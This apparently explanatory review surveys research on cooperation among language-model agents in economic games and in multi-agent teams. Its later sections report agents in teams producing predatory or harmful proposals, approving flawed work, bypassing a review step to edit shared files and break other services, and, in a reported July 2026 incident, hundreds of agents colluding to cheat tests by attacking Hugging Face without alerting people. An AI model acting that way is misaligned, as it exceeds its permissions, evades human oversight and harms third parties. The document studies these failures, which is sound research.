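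The agents' written reasons suggest that some of the cooperation came from poor calculation. One Llama agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff, but in a group of seven it would have received fewer than five tokens in return. It also cited the rewards that a large contribution might earn. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions correctly calculated that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

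The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment the game was based on, participants used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model used more rewards than punishments. Llama agents still contributed about as much as the human participants, who averaged 18.3 tokens. Their infrequent use of punishment might matter more if the group included a persistent free-rider.

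### Egoists, altruists and the wording of the task

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, reached a different conclusion about reasoning models. They placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction peaks at 1 when its block is half full, and it falls faster as the block empties than as it fills.

Suppose an agent lives in a block of 20 residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.80. If it moves to a block with 30, its satisfaction rises to 0.88. But the 19 neighbours it leaves behind lose 0.04 each, and the 30 residents it joins lose 0.02 each, so total satisfaction falls by 1.28. An agent that moved in the other direction would lose a little satisfaction but raise the total.

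Groups of o1-mini and o3-mini agents settled at about 86 per cent of the highest possible total, and almost none of their moves were altruistic. Groups built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached the maximum. More than half of the moves by the Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 agents helped the group without benefiting the agent that moved. Li and colleagues call the first kind of agent "adaptive egoists" and the second "altruistic optimizers". Some of the egoists became less selfish when they could post on a public message board. The o1-mini groups then reached 93 per cent of the maximum, but the o3-mini groups barely improved.

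Li and colleagues describe these tendencies as intrinsic to the models, but they instructed agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total. Backmann and colleagues gave no such instruction, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the least cooperative models in their games. DeepSeek-R1's apparent altruism in the city may therefore reflect Li and colleagues' instruction.

The sacrifices may not have been altruistic either. Every agent has the maximum satisfaction of 1 when all nine blocks are half full, so a selfish agent that planned ahead could accept a small loss now to help bring about that result. The percentages for Gemini are also consistent with only 13 moves, so they may be based on very few decisions.

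### Training a model on moral rewards

Training might produce a more lasting commitment than prompts, whose effects are so unstable. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the deontological and utilitarian rewards they had earlier used with simpler learners.

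The model learned to act on these rewards, and further training on a moral reward could undo a selfish strategy it had already learned. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games with two actions each. This is evidence that the model did more than memorise an answer to one game, but the new games had nearly the same format. An agent that negotiates contracts or manages a budget would have to recognise dilemmas that aren't presented as payoff tables.

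Backmann and colleagues note that earlier work found that training models for moral alignment could encourage cooperation but also make them more vulnerable to exploitation by self-interested partners.

### Paying when there is nothing to protect

The clearest evidence of habit comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). It uses the collective-risk game from Fernández Domingos and colleagues' delegation experiment, in which six players with 40 units each must together pay 120 over ten rounds to avoid a possible disaster. Huynh and colleagues varied *p*, the probability that a group that falls short loses its remaining money. If the players split the 120 equally, each keeps 20, while a group that pays nothing keeps 40(1 − *p*) each on average, so reaching the target benefits the group only if *p* is above one half.

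At *p* = 0 there is no disaster to prevent. Paying costs the agent money and helps nobody, so neither fear of risk nor concern for the others can explain it. The table gives the average amount each agent paid when it played with copies of itself. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral language and said that only the agent's own cash mattered:

| Model | *p* = 0, original prompt | *p* = 0, own cash only | *p* = 0.1, own cash only | *p* = 0.9, own cash only |
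|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models paid when there was no risk. In that prompt, the group "must" reach its target, so the agents might just have been following an instruction. But the same four models kept paying when the researchers removed this and other loaded words. Stating a selfish goal then stopped nearly all payments by Claude and Gemini but hardly changed Grok's. For Claude and Gemini, paying a fair share is therefore a default that one sentence can override.

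GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to calculating what to pay. Under the original prompt, it paid nothing at zero risk and an equal share at every other risk level. It also paid less at low risk, but only after the researchers stated the selfish goal. The equal payments by Claude and Gemini at a risk of 0.1 are harder to interpret, because an agent strongly averse to losing everything might also pay.

When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT agents mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but their payments in the game stayed almost the same. This gap is not necessarily a mistake, because the original prompt did not tell them to maximise their earnings.

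The habit depended partly on how other players behaved. With partners that always paid the maximum or always paid nothing, Claude, Gemini and GPT agents almost stopped paying once further payments could not affect the outcome. Qwen and Grok agents kept paying and wasted 8 to 16 units per game. Some of this waste may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt did not show the running total.

Groups can also fail when their agents have different habits. Qwen agents usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents paid exactly their share and nobody covered the 2 units the Qwen agent left unpaid. Grok agents overpaid, which wasted money in all-Grok groups, but adding one Grok agent to five Qwen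 agents was usually enough for the group to reach the target.

### The same dilemma in different units

An agent that acts on a principle or calculates well should play the same way when every penalty is multiplied by the same number. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They multiplied the penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The English prompt also told each agent to minimise its own total penalty.

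The last two columns show how many percentage points more an agent cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative than when it called it selfish:

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Difference, all penalties 1 or less | Difference, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
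| **Qwen3-235B** | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the scale, though the change was modest for Claude and Qwen. A moral preference could explain some changes. If an agent gave avoiding betrayal a fixed moral weight, that weight would matter less as the penalties grew, and the agent would defect more. Grok did the reverse, mostly defecting when the penalties were very small and cooperating when they were larger.

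Even more strangely, Qwen and Grok agents cooperated more at every scale when the prompt gave them a selfish persona, while Claude and Gemini agents did so only when the numbers were small. This is possibly because the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so an agent told to be cooperative might take this to mean cooperating with the police. But that would not explain why scale mattered only for Claude and Gemini, and Han and colleagues do not identify a cause.

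Sensitivity to scale also differed between the five prompt languages, by a factor of about two for each model. But the Arabic and Chinese versions also described the outcomes as penalties while telling the agent to maximise a reward, so these results are poor evidence about culture. They do show that a cooperation rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another prompt describing the same game.

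### Cooperation among agents told to be selfish

Many businesses will give their agents a goal, which can matter more than the model's default. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) placed five small language models in an economy where generating text uses energy. An agent with no energy shuts down until another agent donates some. A model with *S* billion parameters uses 0.015 × *T* × √*S* units of energy to generate *T* tokens, or pieces of text. A 2,000-token response therefore uses 60 units for a model with four billion parameters and 90 units for one with nine billion. The agents earn between 200 and 800 units by answering exam questions correctly.

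When researchers changed the agents' goal from maximising their own energy to maximising the group's total, the agents began donating energy to revive others and sometimes shut down as a result. Because the donations began with the new goal, they are better evidence that the agents follow instructions than that they act on a principle of rescuing others. In another version, agents could sabotage each other at little loss to themselves but rarely did, even when their goal was to maximise their own energy. That might reflect restraint, or the agents might have had better uses for their turn. Some competitive agents did give the others self-serving advice.

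In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every agent to maximise its own points and changed the rules of the games, rather than trying to give agents moral motives. They argue that moral prompts and training work only if users or developers choose to apply them, and that competition may favour those who do not. They tested four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with six model settings: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

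When the agents played once with no further rules, the newer models nearly always defected, including those that did not use extended reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The models that defected were following their instruction, so the result does not show how they would act without it. But none of the newer models had a principle against free-riding strong enough to override the instruction.

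Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of making cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and see each other's recent moves.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round but see how a new partner has behaved towards others.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
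- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Suppose two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A contract could require a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector would then end up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Alternatively, a mediator could act for agents that delegate to it, cooperating if both delegate and defecting if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting directly.

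In the experiments, the agents had to write the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and vote on them. The table measures average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. In the last column, more successful models have gradually replaced less successful ones:

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
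| **Reputation, with partners' earlier partners** | 0.23 | not tested |
| **Reputation, partners' own record only** | 0.32 | not tested |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish agents, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Contracts benefited some models more than others. In the mixed population, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if every agent had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

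The agents most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by what a rational opponent would do, which suggests that they were calculating. But they calculated imperfectly. Under the reputation rules, agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though a selfish agent then has less reason to protect its reputation. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

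### Hundreds of agents

Users may also abandon a cooperative model if another one earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having models write strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into programs, 9,216 in total. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies and others for strategies that served the group.

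The prompts worked as intended. In a public goods game, Claude's group-minded strategies cooperated in 68 per cent of the situations tested and its selfish ones in 8 per cent. The gap was smaller for Gemini, whose strategies cooperated in 39 and 14 per cent of situations respectively.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. Users who saw that another user's agent had earned more tended to copy that choice. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the best:

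| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In small groups, group-minded agents are sometimes grouped mostly with each other by chance and earn enough for others to copy them. But nearly every group of 64 contains many selfish agents, which earn more than the cooperators. The collective-risk game also makes cooperation harder to sustain because only half the group needs to contribute. When a large majority is group-minded, more agents contribute than necessary, so a selfish agent can hold back without causing a disaster.

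Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can favour cooperation if the groups stay the same size. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to the others. At a risk of 0.9, the groups that selection produced reached their target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. When groups of six came from a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. Within one group, the agent that contributes less always earns more than its partners, but across many groups it also loses from the failures it causes.

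Willis and colleagues assume that agents are anonymous and cannot talk to each other or choose their partners. These assumptions rule out most of the mechanisms in CoopEval, under which selection strengthened cooperation.

Most of the 2026 experiments used small, inexpensive models, because running thousands of games is costly and businesses are likely to deploy such models in large numbers. None tested the developers' strongest current models. A more capable agent might design a better contract or notice when a contribution is useless, but the newer models in CoopEval defected more reliably than GPT-4o when no mechanism gave them a reason to cooperate.

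## What happens when one member of an AI team objects?

When one company sets up a team of language-model agents to write a report or a program, the agents share a goal, so they do not face a social dilemma. A member that considers the work wrong can refuse to do its part. It can also object, which here means telling its teammates that something is wrong. In either case, the rest of the team may carry on without it.

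One might expect several agents trained to behave ethically to catch each other's lapses. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams built on the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the client's business goals better and behaved less ethically. (Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

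### Twelve tasks for a single agent or a team

Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy, and the researchers based them on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. The lender Countrywide Financial, for example, paid $335 million to settle claims that it had discriminated against minority borrowers. In the matching task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. It says that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinance their loans or pay late fees.

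The consultancy team's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and its communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing.

The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In these teams, a manager divided the job between coding agents, which then had to approve each other's work.

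| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten consultancy proposals** | ratings on six criteria, such as savings and value to the client | ratings on eight criteria, such as privacy and non-discrimination |
| **News recommendations** | total views | share of false articles |
| **Sepsis treatment** | average cost per patient | share of sepsis cases missed |

The researchers evaluated the software by running it. They scored the proposals by averaging ratings from seven language models on a scale of 1 to 7. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

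For Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams on the ethics of their proposals. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned nearly full marks for ethics, but this accounted for only 0.64 points of the gap, or 22 per cent. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained.

Refusals made so little difference because single agents also scored well when they did the job, averaging 5.75 compared with 6.86 for refusals. When asked to help a social media company grow, for instance, single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41.

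In one run of the lending task, an agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed finding customers in postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some members of the team had raised ethical concerns, but the proposal reflected them only in a plan to compile documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

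### How far to trust the scores

A language model might reward a proposal for sounding responsible. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know whether a proposal came from a team or a single agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a smaller gap than in the models' ratings of the same proposals, which averaged 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were paid online workers, not ethicists. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no measure of how much raters would agree.

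The scoring also creates part of the trade-off between business and ethics. The business score depends partly on whether a proposal addresses the client's problem "rather than pivoting" to a different or more ethical one. An agent that offers the bank an honest way to make money may therefore score lower on business. This does not affect the ethics gap, but it makes the teams' business advantage harder to interpret.

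The scenarios were also deliberately selected, and each makes an unethical answer profitable. Enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, since they also depend on an agency's powers, budget and politics. Shen and colleagues claim only that a model that behaves well as a single agent may not do so in a team. Their results do not show how often this happens in ordinary office work.

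### How teams lose objections

Shen and colleagues read the teams' transcripts and found two main reasons for the gap. The first is that dividing a job can hide the ethical question from the agents doing each part. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents that searched the web or made financial projections contributed without considering them. A single agent saw the whole request and always discussed the ethics.

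The news task shows how a team can drop a requirement without anyone deciding to. The team was instructed to keep misinformation below 5 per cent. In one run, one member wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise the spread of misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles first. False stories made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. This looks more like a programming error than a moral choice, and the team would have found it by testing the program against the instructions. But it also means that a team can cause harm without any member seeing anything to object to.

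The second reason is that the other agents ignored objections. In the consultancy, agents focused on their own subtasks did not respond to emails about ethics, and later stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. The agent that wrote the proposal then received material mainly from willing contributors. An objector could withhold its own work, but for most roles a few willing agents could finish the task without it, as in the earlier calculation about refusals.

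When one agent suggested an unethical strategy, teammates who had doubts tended to add warnings or safeguards instead of rejecting it. In the software teams, reviewers could reject a colleague's work but often just ran the existing tests and approved it. One agent designed a news ranking that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking, but it approved the design without mentioning the conflict.

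Teams ignore factual objections too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents tried to agree on answers to mostly factual or technical questions. The agents failed to correct an error in about 94 per cent of the debates that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 37 per cent of those that ended with a right one. The first figure is high partly by definition, since a group that had corrected its errors would usually have got the answer right. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority view. A team may therefore ignore an ethical objection because its agents handle disagreement poorly in general, as well as because of any reluctance to discuss ethics.

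The transcripts make both of Shen and colleagues' explanations plausible but do not show how much each contributes. Measuring this would require changing one thing at a time, for example by showing every member the full request while keeping the division of labour the same.

### Does it help to choose better members?

Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 members to see whether the make-up of a team matters. They varied the chain of command, the roles, who could email whom, and the share of "benign" agents, meaning those without an added instruction to ignore ethics.

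A larger share of benign agents raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. The chain of command had only a small effect. The teams with the best trade-offs, where no other team did better on one score without doing worse on the other, were either all benign or all told to ignore ethics. Adding even a few such agents to a benign team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate business gain. A client that cares about both scores therefore has little reason to mix the two kinds. But a wholly benign team does not solve the problem, because the gap also appeared in the main experiment, where no agent was told to ignore ethics.

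When the researchers told every agent to ignore ethics, single agents in the consultancy refused more often and the gap widened. In the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients whose lives were at risk, while teams were more willing to discharge them to save money. The teams did not reliably preserve the moral constraint that single agents seemed to have.

The results also depend on the model. The table compares Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety when acting as an agent. Each figure is the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

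| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| **News recommendations** | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in two of the three settings, although teams still produced some very unethical proposals for a car plant and an election campaign. Teams also lost most of their business advantage in those two settings. Much of that advantage may have come from their willingness to do what a single agent would not. In the news task, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

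The GPT models showed no general gap between single agents and teams. With GPT-4.1, both scored low on ethics, so teams had little room to score lower. With GPT-5-mini, teams often failed to send emails in the right format, and single agents were more effective. OpenAI did not train these models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also scored them against OpenAI's published rules. Under those rules, single agents scored higher than teams in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario, where they led by 1.4 points.

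Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review, in which agents check each other's work, do not close the gap, but they give no figures for this. They leave other remedies, such as a separate monitoring agent or rules for the whole team, to future work.

### Help that goes around the rules

Language-model agents seldom refuse a teammate's request. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found this even between agents with separate tasks and no shared reward. Two agents worked on a shared set of program files, and each could edit only the files it owned. To change the other's file, an agent was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer then became unavailable.

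Suppose Alice needs a change to Bob's file. She cannot make it and the reviewer does not answer, but Bob can make it for her. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. It stays within Bob's permissions but avoids the review, which existed partly to protect other teams that used the files. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's service, although a safe alternative was available. The first three columns of results come from small repositories (collections of program files) that the researchers built, and the last two from real ones. Ranges cover two versions of the test:

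| Model | Did the favour | Openly refused | Favours that did harm, where harm was possible | Did the favour, real files | Openly refused, real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6-Luna** | 67–70% | 1–2% | 25–50% | 56% | 8% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 42–60% | 0% | 52–70% | 47% | 2% |
| **Gemini-3.7-Flash** | 34–43% | under 1% | 43–75% | 88% | 3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 29% | 3–4% | 0–1% | 89% | 4% |

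Agents that did not do the favour rarely said no. They mostly did nothing, or told the other agent that the change was fine but did not make it. Their inaction stopped the change but gave the other agent no reason to reconsider.

Claude's results show that a model can be ready to help without harming outsiders. Claude did more favours than any other model in the real repositories, and it nearly always found the safe alternative in the built ones. The researchers did not measure harm in the real repositories.

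The favours are weaker evidence that agents will break a rule to help a peer. The instructions told agents to send requests for other agents' files to the reviewer, but did not clearly forbid an owner to edit its own file for someone else. Choudhury and colleagues tested stricter rules with the GPT model:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| **Original instructions** | 86% |
| **Ask only the reviewer for changes** | 61% |
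| **Do only your own task** | 0% |
| **Original instructions, no shared channel** | 20% |

Under the second rule in the table, agents stopped asking each other for favours, but owners still saw the requests to the reviewer in the shared channel and acted on them without being asked. Nearly half of the potentially harmful favours still did harm. The rule that each agent do only its own task, which works like a social law, ended the favours completely. Owners still finished their own work, but with the reviewer away, the agents that needed the changes never finished theirs.

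Removing the shared channel prevented most favours by hiding the requests. In an ordinary team, it would also make objections harder to hear. Telling agents about the effects of their edits reduced harmful favours without reducing the total number. In a run using only tasks where harm was possible, 44 per cent of favours did harm. When an automatic check identified which earlier edits had broken another team's service, that share fell to 21 per cent, and the agents did slightly more favours.

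The GPT agents also helped less when helping competed with their own work. They did favours on 86 per cent of tasks with the usual limit of 15 turns, on 43 per cent with 8 turns, and on none with 4. They could still have helped within 4 turns, since they did so on 87 per cent of tasks when explicitly told to. Helping a peer was therefore a default that a tight turn limit could override, much like the habit of paying a fair share that Huynh and colleagues found in the collective-risk game.

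### Correcting a teammate

An agent may also object to what a teammate is doing. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied this in 720 rounds of a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Four agents built on GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to serve as many soups as possible, and they could chat while they worked. In three quarters of the rounds, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time, in one of three ways:

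- The "reneger" promised to do one thing and did another.
- The "misallocator" took over jobs assigned to its teammates.
- The "disruptor" left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed later steps.

These are failures to do the job, not moral wrongs, but they show what happens after a team notices a problem. With each type, teammates named the culprit in at least 88 per cent of rounds. They less often said what was wrong in the same message:

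| Culprit | Named | Named with a description of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Reneger** | 90% | 61% |
| **Misallocator** | 88% | 54% |
| **Disruptor** | 97% | 31% |

Teams recovered best from the reneger and hardly at all from the disruptor. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on a message that combines blame with a diagnosis. A useful message might say that the pot already has its tomatoes, so the sender will go and serve. Just repeating an order to bring tomatoes does not tell the others how to adjust.

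The explanation is reasonable, but a disruptor's damage is harder to describe and to repair, so the type of culprit may explain both results. Within each type, teams that described the problem served only slightly more soups than the average for teams that had at least named the culprit. With a disruptor, for example, they served 5.0 soups compared with 4.7.

The design also prevented teammates from persuading the culprit, which could respond to criticism in chat but couldn't change its actions as a result. The team could recover only by working around it, and in nearly half of the corrections aimed at a reneger, the agent making the correction took over the work. The consultancy teams worked around their ethical objectors in the same way. An agent that learns to work around an uncooperative teammate needs some other way to tell whether the teammate is sabotaging the job or has a good reason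 to resist it.

Heo and colleagues then told agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown and confront them directly. The table shows the average number of soups served:

| Team | Ordinary instructions | Stronger monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **No culprit** | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| **Reneger** | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| **Misallocator** | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| **Disruptor** | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Normal teams lost 37.5 per cent of their output because agents blamed each other for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Stronger monitoring increased output by 2.1 soups when a team had a disruptor and reduced it by 3 when it did not. If disruptors were the only danger, stronger monitoring would be worthwhile only if nearly 60 per cent of teams contained one. False alarms may reduce output less in slower work, where agents can stop to discuss a problem. When the possible harm is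 serious, preventing it even rarely could justify many interruptions.

### Objectors in the July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of agents objecting outside a designed experiment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They came to share the goal of passing the tests by cheating.

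Two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that 533 agents were active on the message board during the attack, and that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. These agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the results would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

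OpenAI found that a few agents either "walked away" from the group or refused on ethical grounds, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Simon (2026) adds in *The Crowd in the Machine*, a study based on the published investigations, that at least once an agent used a veto to stop another's proposed action. The veto was one of the conventions the agents had developed for sharing resources.

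According to Simon's summary of the investigators' findings, hesitation very rarely changed what an agent did. A handful of agents considered alerting a person, but none did. An agent that left the group avoided doing wrong itself, but hundreds of others remained to continue the attack.

An agent that hesitates could also face pressure from its peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not cause unauthorised harm and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could be manipulated if they fail to distrust goals passed on by their peers.

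The incident is poor evidence of how often agents generally object. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model that was unusually reluctant to give up on impossible tasks. The incident does show that an agent can recognise an action as wrong without refusing it.

### What an objection needs to change the result

An agent can object only to what it can see, but none of these experiments tested whether showing every member the whole task would lead to more objections or better results. The closest test is Choudhury and colleagues' automatic check, which halved the share of harmful favours by showing agents the damage from earlier edits. This is good evidence that information helps agents avoid accidental harm. Most of the agents in the July incident understood what they were joining, so information may help less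 when harm is part of the plan.

An objection also has more force if the team cannot proceed without the objector. The researchers partly tested this with a rule that an agent do only its own task. Only a file's owner could change it, so when the owner was under the rule, the change did not happen. But the owner was following the researchers' instruction rather than raising its own objection, and they tested the rule on only one model. A formal veto may achieve little if its holder does not use it, as with the software reviewers who approved work that conflicted with their own. Every consultancy team needed its communications director, but the director could not act on objections that never reached it. The researchers did not test giving objectors a binding veto.

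If a team can do the work without the objector, and the objector can't veto it, the objector needs someone outside the team who can stop the work. This arrangement remains untested. Choudhury and colleagues deliberately made the reviewer unavailable, and neither the consultancy nor the cooking experiment was designed to test whether agents would report a problem to a person with the power to intervene. In the July incident, some agents thought of alerting someone but did not, which is a reason to test whether agents will use such a channel, as well as whether it works when they do.
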